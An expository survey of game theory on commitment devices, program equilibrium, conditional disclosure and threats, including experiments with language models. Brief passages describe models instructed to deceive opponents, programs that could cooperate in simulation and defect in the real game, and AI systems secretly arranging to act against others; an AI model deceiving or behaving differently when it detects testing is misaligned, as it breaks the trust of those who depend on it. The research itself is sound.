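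In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a very short program can sustain cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each, while a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

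This equilibrium is fragile because the programs defect if their code differs by even an extra space or a renamed variable, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

Tennenholtz's theorem also covers fewer outcomes than the later one. It considers only equilibria in which each player submits a single program, rather than picking one at random, and the programs randomise independently. In the game over the prize, the best such outcome with equal payoffs has each player fighting with probability 5/8. Each then earns 3.125 on average, compared with 5 if they coordinate on a shared coin toss.

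A program can try to predict what unfamiliar code will do before cooperating with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. No opponent can exploit this program if the program's proof method is sound. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of the program find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each copy seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

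A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and makes the same move.

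Suppose two such programs, A and B, meet with ε set to 0.05. Each draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below 0.05. A draws 0.62, so it simulates B. The simulated B draws 0.31, so it simulates A. The simulated A draws 0.03 and cooperates. The simulated B copies that move, and the real A copies the simulated B, so the real A cooperates. B runs a separate chain of simulations and also cooperates. A chain takes 20 draws on average, and fewer than one in a hundred takes more than 100.

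The two programs can be worded differently, or use different values of ε, and still cooperate. If A meets a program that always defects, A cooperates by accident 5% of the time. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. With these payoffs and ε no greater than one third, no program that reliably finishes running can average more than 3 against A.

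Oesterheld's program only needs to be able to run the opponent's code, but it sometimes cooperates with opponents that don't deserve it, and it requires a lot of computation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on the practical obstacles to program equilibrium, suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

Real parties may see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which opponent it faces. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs spread.

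### Commitments when types are hidden

The theorems so far assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the analysis to players with private information, who make conditional commitments when each knows its own type but not the other's. Forges proves that they can achieve exactly those feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and give every type at least its punishment payoff.

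When the parties want the same thing, incentive compatibility is easy to satisfy, and a commitment can even serve as a message. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure that is equally likely to be buried at any of three places. One person lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is buried where they live. They cannot talk, and they must meet at the right place to dig it up. Without commitment devices, they can succeed at most two thirds of the time.

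Now suppose each person can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays at their own home, or a "flexible" one. The flexible device goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. Each person chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their own home, and the two always find it.

Countries 1 and 2 have opposing interests, so the condition matters more. Binding plans still cannot guarantee peace, but within Forges's limits they can lower the chance of war to one quarter, compared with one half when country 1 makes its low offer.

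The countries would bind themselves to a plan that gives a weak country 2 a share of 0.4. A strong country 2 would get 0.7 half the time and fight the other half. A weak country 2 that pretended to be strong would average 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it would gain nothing by lying.

Country 1 gets 0.4 on average under this plan, less than the 0.5 it gets from its low offer. It accepts only because country 2 has bound itself to fight if country 1 refuses. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that binding promises also cannot get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on ordinary trade.

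Commitment can still do more than repetition when players' types are hidden. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games*, a later work by Forges, compares the two in a class of games that includes voluntary contributions to public goods. Players who can make binding commitments can obtain any equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game, but repetition cannot always produce the payoffs that commitment can.

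### Experiments with people and learning agents

James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested binding offers in an experiment, *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). Subjects first played the ordinary game. In later rounds, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating, and the experimenters enforced the offers. In theory, everyone should then have cooperated, but the cooperation rate rose from about a quarter to only about a half. The subjects' feelings about fairness seemed to influence how they responded to the payments.

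In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied artificial agents that learned by trial and error to increase their own numerical rewards. The agents could agree to binding contracts that transferred reward from one agent to another depending on what happened. With a wide enough choice of contracts, the agents should in theory always reach the highest total reward. In practice, they learned to do so in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and simulations of traffic and pollution.

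Zhu and colleagues tested commitments that involve no payments. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The software carries out the plan if all the agents commit; otherwise, they all choose freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with this method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when they had no joint commitment. Agents trained separately without commitments ended up defecting, as did agents using the contract method from *Get It in Writing*. This is only weak evidence against contracts, because Zhu and colleagues did not give the contract method a specially chosen set of contracts or hand-written rules, and the agents in *Get It in Writing* had succeeded in the same game.

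Another test used a game in which one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1. No agreement about a single round can benefit both, and agents without longer commitments earned nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained 1 over every two rounds. A commitment may therefore have to cover a long enough period for both parties to benefit.

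The method also worked with up to ten agents in a game about contributing to a common fund, where they accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. But training in this test penalized the agents for proposals that would leave any of them worse off than having no deal, and real negotiators have no such incentive to look after each other.

### Tests with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write useful agreements for themselves. It used six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

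In the contract version, each model proposed payments between the players that depended on their actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. With the payoffs used above, a contract could require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating would then yield 3 whatever the other player did, while defecting would yield 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so each player would do better to cooperate.

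Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives. Models could play repeatedly with the same partner, or play with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. They could also delegate their decision to a mediator, a set of public rules that chose their actions based on who else had delegated. In the table, a score of 0 means everyone defected, and a score of 1 matches the payoff from full cooperation.

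| Arrangement | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners with known histories | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The best models could cooperate almost perfectly with contracts, mediators or repetition, so the differences in the first column mainly reflect how well weaker models cooperated. For example, GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to use a good mediator but accepted contracts more reliably.

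The models also did unequally well under contracts, which the average doesn't show. One version of Gemini scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can therefore produce a large total gain without protecting each party's share of it.

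In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied whether language models could use each other's code. They first showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model answered correctly 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled all names.

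They then had copies of a model called Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, and then each model could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some models had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and others only to maximise their score. The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied mainly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules such as copying the opponent's last action. Such rules can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when neither player can see the other's code. A one-round game would be a stronger test, because the programs would have no history to rely on.

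### Who enforces the commitment

In all these experiments, software or the experimenters enforced the agreements, so players could not withhold a payment, dispute what had happened or replace a program after showing it to the other side. The experiments test whether people and machines can find and accept useful commitments, but not whether anyone can enforce them. Contracts with payments also require a form of payment that both sides value. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which may be worth much less to the recipient than to the giver.

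In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers how advanced AI systems might make commitments without a central authority to punish them. They could read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, but systems produced by large-scale training may be as hard to understand as human brains. A system might redesign itself to be easier to read, but others would still have to check that it had not secretly arranged something beforehand, such as leaving another program to act against them.

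The systems could instead build a much more powerful arbitrator to judge whether each intended to keep its word. Leskelä doubts that extra computing power would always be enough, since researchers cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to grow as the systems it judged became more capable, and it could cost more to run than the deals it made possible were worth.

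Parties can also build on existing trust, which takes fewer resources. If A can check B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, B can vouch for C to A and for A to C. This works only if B is honest and such links connect the parties who need a deal.

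## Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

With commitments alone, the two countries still face a one-in-four chance of war, because a weak country 2 can claim to be strong. Inspection alone fails because country 1 would use what it learned to attack country 2's weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton combine the two remedies. Each party appoints a device that controls the party's actions and disclosures. The device discloses the party's private information only to devices that have bound their own parties to the agreed outcome and to not exploiting what they learn.

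Country 2 can make its disclosure conditional instead of opening its bases or staying silent. It can bind itself to disclose everything if country 1 has bound itself to suitable terms, and to disclose nothing otherwise.

### Settling at the odds of winning

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution to the weak-point example, country 2 receives a share of the territory equal to its chance of winning a war, which is 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1's device commits it to this division and to leaving the weak point alone. Country 2's device checks for both commitments. If both are present, it discloses country 2's strength, along with the vulnerable site, because inspectors cannot learn one without the other. Otherwise, country 2 discloses nothing and fights. Country 1 fights if country 2 does not disclose.

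Each country gets what it would expect from a war, without the loss of 0.1 from fighting. Clifton describes an equivalent arrangement, a lottery in which country 2 wins the whole territory with probability 0.8 or 0.2. A lottery would also work for a prize that the countries could not divide, as long as the loser had committed to accepting the result.

| Arrangement | Country 1's average payoff | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 | Chance of war |
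|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, no disclosure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| Binding plans without evidence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1/4 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neither country gains by refusing to take part. If country 1 refuses, country 2 fights whatever its type, and country 1 gets 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. If country 2 refuses, it gets at most 0.7 from war if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Country 1 could punish it further by attacking one of the two sites at random, which would lower country 2's payoff by another 0.075 on average.

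Country 1 gains nothing from this settlement compared with its original low offer, and country 2 receives the whole saving from avoiding war. Other settlements divide the saving differently. If a strong country 2 received 0.75 and a weak one 0.15, country 1 would average 0.55, and both types of country 2 would still do better than by fighting.

### Why the weak country cannot bluff

The settlement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would get 0.8 instead of 0.2 if it could pass for a strong one. The settlement would therefore collapse if country 1 had to rely on country 2's own claim about its strength.

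No other peaceful settlement would survive without verification either. As in the version without a weak point, both types of country 2 would have to receive the same share, but a strong country 2 needs at least 0.7 and country 1 will concede at most 0.6. Even if country 1 threatened a random attack as well as war, a strong country 2 would still need 0.625.

Verification removes the need for incentive compatibility because country 1's device gives the larger share only to a country that has proved it is strong. A weak country 2 may prefer that share but cannot get it. It can either disclose honestly and receive 0.2 or refuse and receive at most 0.1.

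The mediator that Hörner and colleagues studied had to let some pairs of strong countries go to war so that weak countries would risk war by bluffing. Conditional disclosure doesn't need this deterrent.

### The theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the same method works in any game of this kind, with any number of players. Suppose player i has type t and the other players have types s, which player i does not know. The players want to carry out a plan μ(t, s), which assigns an action to everyone for each combination of types and may use a shared random signal. Player i then expects

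x_i(t) = E[u_i(t, s, μ(t, s))],

where u_i is player i's payoff and E is the average over the types the others might have, given what player i knows. A set of payoffs is feasible if some plan produces it.

The payoffs must also be high enough that no player would rather be punished. Let P_i(s) be the action the other players take together to punish player i, which can depend on their own types. The condition is that for every player i there is some punishment for which

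x_i(t) ≥ max_a E[u_i(t, s, a, P_i(s))] for every type t,

where a is player i's own action. The right-hand side is the best that player i can do while the others punish it. A single punishment rule has to deter every type of player i, because the punishers may not know which type they face.

The theorem states that the equilibrium payoffs of the game with conditional disclosure are exactly those that meet these two conditions. Forges's theorem for commitments without evidence also requires that

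x_i(t) ≥ E[u_i(t, s, μ(t′, s))] for every false type t′,

which means that player i must not gain from the plan if it claims to be type t′. Conditional disclosure removes this third condition.

If the original game has an equilibrium, at least one efficient outcome meets the remaining two conditions. In that equilibrium, each player does at least as well as under some punishment, because the others could punish it simply by continuing to play as they do. The players can replace any wasteful result, such as a war, with an efficient one that leaves none worse off.

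### How the proof works

In the proof, the agreed device discloses its owner's type to every player who has also submitted that device. If all the players have submitted it, it carries out its owner's part of the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the punishment. These rules are not circular, because each device responds to which devices the others have submitted, not to what those devices do.

If every player submits the agreed device, they all learn each other's types and have the information they need to carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate a punishment that depends on those types. They disclose nothing to the deviator, who therefore gets at most the right-hand side of the punishment condition. This is no more than the plan offered, so no player gains by deviating.

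Conversely, every equilibrium gives each player at least its punishment payoff, because a player who would get less could do better by submitting a device that ignores the others and takes its own best action.

The punishers have to keep their information from the deviator because it would help the deviator resist. Suppose three countries make a deal and one breaks it. The other two may need to compare their strengths to decide which of them should retaliate. If the country that broke the deal knew which one would retaliate, it could move its defences to the border with that country.

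In the weak-point example, if country 1 refuses the deal and country 2 keeps its secret, country 1 does not risk attacking either site and averages 0.4 from war. If country 2 had already disclosed the site, attacking it would add 0.05, raising country 1's average to 0.45. A settlement that gave a strong country 2 a share of 0.88 and a weak one 0.28 would leave country 1 with 0.42 on average. Country 1 would therefore accept the settlement if refusing it left the site secret, but not if country 2 had already disclosed the site.

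According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, this problem limits an earlier proposal by Peters and Szentes (2012). The devices in that proposal also disclose their owners' types and punish players who do not disclose, but they disclose unconditionally. A deviator can therefore exploit the players trying to punish it, and fewer outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

### Secrets that expose no weakness

Conditional disclosure can help even when the private information doesn't reveal a target for attack. When the two firms in the contest described earlier don't disclose how much they value the prize, their combined earnings after paying their bids average 1/3.

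Without evidence of each other's values, the firms could commit to bidding nothing and let a coin toss decide the winner. This would raise their average combined payoff to 1/2, but the prize would often go to the firm that valued it less. With conditional disclosure, the firms can compare their values and have only the higher-value firm make a tiny bid, which raises the average combined payoff to almost 2/3. If the winning bid were 0.01, a firm that values the prize at 0.8 would have an expected payoff of about 0.63, compared with 0.32 in the original contest.

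The firms need both evidence and commitment. Each would claim the higher value if it didn't have to provide evidence, and without commitment, the lower-value firm would bid more than the tiny amount it had been told to expect. If a seller receives the bids, the firms' gain comes partly at the seller's expense.

Another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton shows that partial disclosure is not always enough. A village at the foot of a mountain has warriors hidden above it, and those camped higher up are stronger. If war comes, an invader will try to land paratroopers near the warriors, while the village wants them to land far from its houses. A village with weak warriors does not want to reveal their strength, because the invader would then know they are camped low on the mountain and would try to land paratroopers closer to the houses.

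Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they go to war. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, villages with strength below about 0.38 disclose nothing and go to war, although they could prove any true fact about their warriors. For villages with strength between about 0.18 and 0.38, a peaceful settlement would make the invader better off and the village no worse off. But weaker villages would claim to be stronger to get better terms, so the settlement needs disclosure that depends on the invader's commitments.

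### A program that makes two checks

Each device in the proof works only if the other players use the exact devices agreed on. To relax this requirement, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that evaluates other programs by their decisions. It extends Oesterheld's method, in which each program usually simulates the other but occasionally cooperates without doing so.

Other players can run the program to find out whether it will disclose to them and what action it will take. Before acting, the program makes the same two checks on them. It first simulates their disclosure decisions and punishes if any player refuses to disclose. If all disclose, it simulates their actions, then carries out its part of the plan if they all carry out theirs and punishes otherwise.

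It decides whether to disclose by similar rules. It discloses if the others disclose and follow the plan. If the plan has broken down, it discloses only to players who disclose to it and join in the punishment, so that the punishers can coordinate.

Each check runs another program, which makes its own checks, so the simulations could continue forever. To stop them, the programs read a random number between 0 and 1 at each level of simulation. If the number is below a small threshold ε, a program at that level discloses without checking.

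A program cannot carry out the plan until it knows the other players' types, so the chain ends after two low numbers in a row, not one. The first makes the programs at that level disclose, and the second lets them confirm that everyone else will disclose, so they can safely act. Every program above that level then finds that the others disclose and cooperate, and does the same.

A deviator can sometimes exploit this unconditional cooperation. It faces punishment whenever the first two random numbers are both at least ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)². In the remaining cases, it might get the highest payoff in the game, ū. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player can gain at most

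ū((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

by deviating. When ε is 0.01, this is about 2% of the maximum payoff. The programs therefore form only an approximate equilibrium, in which a deviation may pay slightly.

In the weak-point example, the bound is more pessimistic than necessary. At best, country 1 could take the whole territory and make a successful attack, for a total payoff of 1.05. If it achieved this 2% of the time and got its punishment payoff of 0.4 otherwise, it would average about 0.41, well below the 0.5 it gets from the settlement.

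A smaller ε reduces the gain from cheating but makes the chain of simulations much longer. If ε is 0.01, two numbers in a row below ε take about 10,000 levels to appear on average. When two copies of the program meet, the number of simulations doubles at each level. No computer could run them all separately, so the programs would have to store and reuse earlier results. If ε is 0.1, the chain still averages about 110 levels, and the bound on the gain from cheating rises to 23% of the maximum payoff.

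The method also makes occasional mistakes. To avoid an endless loop, the program sometimes stops checking another program as soon as that program tries to run its own simulation. It may then punish a player who would have cooperated.

### The shared random signal

The programs at each level have to read the same random number. They all stop together if that number is below 0.01, which happens one time in a hundred. If eight simulations each drew their own number, the chance of all eight being below 0.01 would be one in 10 quadrillion.

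DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players could carry out a plan such as a lottery by using the same natural source of randomness instead of trusting someone to supply it. The signal for the simulations must also give each level its own number without revealing which level a program is on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Someone has to build and run this system, and both sides have to trust it.

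*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how much programs can achieve with and without shared randomness. Its games have no private information, but the programs face the same problem of runaway simulations. If a program simulates each of two others with probability 0.99, it starts 1.98 simulations on average, and each of those starts more.

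In this solution, each program receives a shared list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. That count is the maximum depth of its simulations. When it simulates the other programs, it removes numbers from the front of the list it gives them, so their counts are smaller and the process must end. The simulated programs cannot detect that their lists have been shortened.

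Looking back over several steps also helps programs decide whom to punish. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11 when nobody responds and 8 when only player 1 penalises it, both more than it gets by cooperating. Defecting leaves player 2 worse off only if player 1 penalises it and player 3 also defects in response, which reduces its payoff to 5.

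Player 1 therefore has to know who defected first. If it simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 was punishing player 3. Oesterheld's earlier program cannot resolve this ambiguity, because it looks only one step back and can simulate only one other player without risking an endless chain of simulations.

Cooper and colleagues show that their programs, when given shared randomness, can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its punishment payoff. Without shared randomness, a version of their program can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, but programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Shared randomness therefore affects which agreements are possible, as well as how quickly the programs finish.

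### Copies in a sealed box

An opponent who can read a program's code may learn the secret it contains before committing to anything. In the weak-point example, country 1 could learn which site is vulnerable by reading the code of country 2's device, and then refuse the deal.

An inventor who discloses a design before the other side is bound risks not being paid for it. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and showed officials his design to claim a prize, but he then spent about forty years trying to collect it. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), a study of 1,600 start-ups cited by Stephenson and colleagues, found that many ventures and investors never formed a relationship, possibly because the entrepreneurs were wary of disclosing inventions that the investors could imitate.

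DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that AI agents place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They work out what each agent's device would do and whether it would disclose information, and report only those decisions to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

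The box could also reduce how much the parties need to disclose. Clifton suggests that the copies send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. Country 1 would then learn the size of country 2's share, which reveals country 2's strength, but not the location of the weak point. Country 1 could not exploit the weak point even if it broke its promise not to attack later.

Blocking every leak would be difficult because even a tiny signal could reveal the site. There are only two possible sites, so country 1's copy could identify the right one by proposing a share of 0.801 if it is the first and 0.800 if it is the second. The box would have to limit the form and timing of its reports as well as their stated content.

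The box enforces secrecy but makes no strategic decisions, so the parties do not need a mediator, which may have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work by Akbarpour and Li (2020) on auctioneers who can exploit what they learn from bidders. That ability makes many standard auction designs unworkable unless the auctioneers are also bound.

The parties would still have to trust whoever built the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that secure multi-party computation might help. These cryptographic methods let several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The invention sale that Stephenson and colleagues propose relies on secure hardware instead, and protects only secrets worth less than a certain amount.

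Neither method solves the authenticity problem, because the copy in the box may not match the agent outside it.

### Devices from different developers

The original agents also have to understand each other's devices. In a neural network, a commitment may be spread across a huge number of learned parameters rather than appear as a separate rule that anyone can read. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by different developers could interpret each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. An agent that could not confirm the other's commitment would refuse to disclose, even if the commitment were real. Zhu and colleagues also warn that having to reveal source code may make the scheme impractical and lead to incompatible devices.

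The program with two checks reduces this problem because it can cooperate with programs written differently. The developers must still agree on the plan, the form of disclosure and the shared random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that developers could replace the program's fixed decisions with strategies learned by neural networks. Hutter (2021) did this with a simpler family of programs, but DiGiovanni and Clifton left open how to do it with theirs. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and the ability to commit that the theorem assumes.

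Some private information may be too complicated to disclose in a usable form. Clifton gives the example of advanced AI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that an opponent could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations of their behaviour. Checking that they had disclosed the right information might be just as hard.

Competition could also prevent agents from developing these abilities in time. An agent that spent months making itself easier to inspect might fall behind a rival that spent them gaining power. Early AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect an opponent or design a more transparent successor. Both possibilities are speculative, but they concern the period when the parties would have had the least time to prepare.

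### An efficient equilibrium is not the only one

Clifton argues that conditional disclosure always makes an efficient equilibrium available, so parties that don't use it must have been unable to. But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and Clifton lists settling on one as a separate possibility, though he thinks it unlikely.

In the weak-point example, the original outcome, in which war breaks out half the time, remains an equilibrium even when both countries have perfect devices. Suppose country 1 submits a device that always offers 0.1, and country 2 submits one that never discloses and fights only if country 2 is strong. Neither country gains by changing only its own device. Disclosure would not raise country 2's offer, because country 1's device ignores it, and country 1 cannot do better while country 2 reveals nothing.

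Two countries that both want an efficient outcome can still fight if they choose different ones. Country 1 might submit a device that gives country 2 a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak, while country 2's device might require 0.9 and 0.3. Either settlement would avoid war and could be an equilibrium if both devices supported it. But because the devices do not match, country 2 discloses nothing and the countries fight.

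## When the same devices bind threats

Several of the arrangements above depend on punishment. For example, country 1 accepted the plan that cut the chance of war to one quarter only because country 2 had bound itself to fight otherwise. A weak country 2 would rather take any offer above 0.1 than fight, so country 1 could have ignored its threat without a commitment device. The same device would work just as well for a country that only wanted a larger share.

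### Threats, promises and warnings

A threat is a commitment to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying out the threat would leave oneself worse off. A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants, even though one would later prefer not to. A warning is only a statement of what the speaker would do anyway, so it needs evidence but no commitment device.

*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) uses looser definitions, in which a promise usually declares an intent to cooperate and a threat an intent to compete. Conditional commitments do not fit these definitions well. The flexible lawyer in the divorce example cooperates with one kind of opponent and attacks all others. Under the stricter definitions, the lawyer's cooperation is a promise and the aggression is a warning, because a spouse in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be aggressive anyway.

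A union's announcement that it will strike can be a warning or a threat. Suppose a strike would win the workers 6 in extra pay. If it would cost them 3 in lost wages, they would strike even without a prior commitment, so the announcement is a warning. If it would cost them 8, the announcement is a threat, and the employer has little reason to believe it unless the union has committed itself, for example by staking its leaders' jobs on a walkout. A plaintiff who expects to win 60 at a cost of 20 is giving a warning when he says he will sue. One who expects to win only 10 at the same cost is making a threat. He can make it credible by paying his lawyer enough of that cost in advance, as a non-refundable fee, to make suing worthwhile.

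Harm is harder to define, because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. A strike harms the employer compared with a normal working week. But if the old contract has expired, the workers are only declining to sell their labour, and an offer to return for higher pay looks like an ordinary price. A lawsuit harms the defendant compared with being left alone, but if he owes the money and the comparison is with paying it, he loses only his legal costs.

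Deterrence meets the definition of a threat, since a state that promises to retaliate commits itself to an act that would hurt both itself and its opponent. Many people would distinguish it from extortion, because a state that gives in to a deterrent keeps everything it had, while a victim of extortion hands something over. This distinction works only if the parties agree on who had what, and in a territorial dispute each country can describe its own threat as defence.

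The most useful baseline for predicting what a device will do is what its owner would do without it, because anyone who knows the payoffs can work that out. This baseline does not distinguish deterrence from extortion. That requires a separate judgment about what each side is entitled to, which cannot be worked out from the payoffs.

### An extortion case

Suppose a target holds 100. A threatener can destroy 60 of it at a cost to itself of 10, and demands 50.

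| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Target pays | 50 | 50 |
| Target refuses, threatener destroys 60 | 40 | −10 |

Without a commitment device the threat is not credible, because once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 10 and gain nothing by carrying it out. If a device will destroy the 60 automatically when the target refuses, the target keeps 50 by paying and 40 by refusing, so it pays. But if the target has already bound itself to refuse and the threatener does not know this, the device carries out the threat and the two sides lose 70 between them.

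Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a general condition for when such threats work. A party that commits first can force the second party to accept an outcome x if it can also bring about some outcome y for which

y₂ < x₂,

where the subscript marks the second party's payoff. Here the threatener can leave the target with 40, so it can demand anything up to 60. The condition does not mention the threatener's own payoff in y. If the target is certain that the device works, the threat succeeds even if carrying it out would cost the threatener 1,000, because the threatener never expects to pay that cost. In Landis and Schwartzbach's own example, one player owns a coin and the other can set off a nuclear war that would destroy both. With a perfect device, the second player gets the coin.

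Extortion often requires a promise as well as a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the data. Similarly, if the target in the example expects a second demand for its remaining 50, it should refuse the first, since refusing leaves it with 40 and paying twice leaves it with nothing. A device that bound the threatener to make no further demands would therefore make the first demand more likely to succeed.

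### Exploitation as an equilibrium

The commitment folk theorem allows very unequal outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players bind themselves to a plan in which, with probability 0.6, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. Player 1 averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and player 2 averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If player 2 rejects the plan, player 1's device defects and player 2 gets at most 1, so player 2 accepts. Player 1 could raise its average to about 4.33 before player 2 became indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

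This plan uses the same kind of device and the same punishment as the fair plan. Here too, whether player 1 has exploited player 2 depends on the baseline, because player 2 does slightly better than with no devices but much worse than under the fair plan.

The theorem applies to the extortion case too. The target's punishment payoff is 40 and the threatener's is 0, so any payment from 0 to 60 can be an equilibrium. If one party can commit before the other, it can choose the payment it likes best.

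### Contracts that let one party go first

Smart contracts are an existing technology that comes close to the devices in these models. They are programs stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read a deployed contract, and even its creator cannot change it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) points out that a player can use such a contract to commit to acting irrationally in some situations, which makes "otherwise noncredible threats" credible. In their model, being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can deploy an empty one.

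Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, apply this to currency exchanges on blockchains. They compare the operators who process trades to vendors selling popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. A popsicle is worth 1 to the buyer. If the buyer loses a tenth of that value by walking on to the next vendor, competition from the second vendor limits the first to a price of 0.1, and the buyer keeps 0.9.

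If the first vendor can commit before the others and make its price depend on their commitments, it can bind itself to undercut any rival that does not commit to a higher price than its own. The rivals would have earned nothing in the ordinary game, so they lose nothing by committing to higher prices. The first vendor can then charge the buyer the full value of 1. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone could carry out this attack today, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions, but they worry that future blockchains will allow it.

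Buyers can also use commitments to combine against the seller in an auction, as *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) describes. In the version that Landis and Schwartzbach summarise, users compete to have an operator process their transactions. The first user to commit gets its own transaction processed for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space, which leaves all the users better off at the operator's expense.

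Even a contract designed to protect both sides may be open to attack. One escrow contract for digital goods requires deposits from both buyer and seller. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks whether the seller sent the right item, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 50 and each deposit is 20. An honest sale leaves the buyer 50 better off. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to accepting the right one and falsely claiming it is wrong. If the buyer complies, it gets the item but loses its deposit, for a gain of 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. If it refuses, it gets its money back but gains nothing, so it complies.

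The seller receives the same 50 either way, so only a seller who at least slightly wants to hurt the buyer has a reason to carry out the attack. A deposit above 50 would prevent it in this simplified version, but no deposit is large enough in the full version, which also lets the parties submit garbage.

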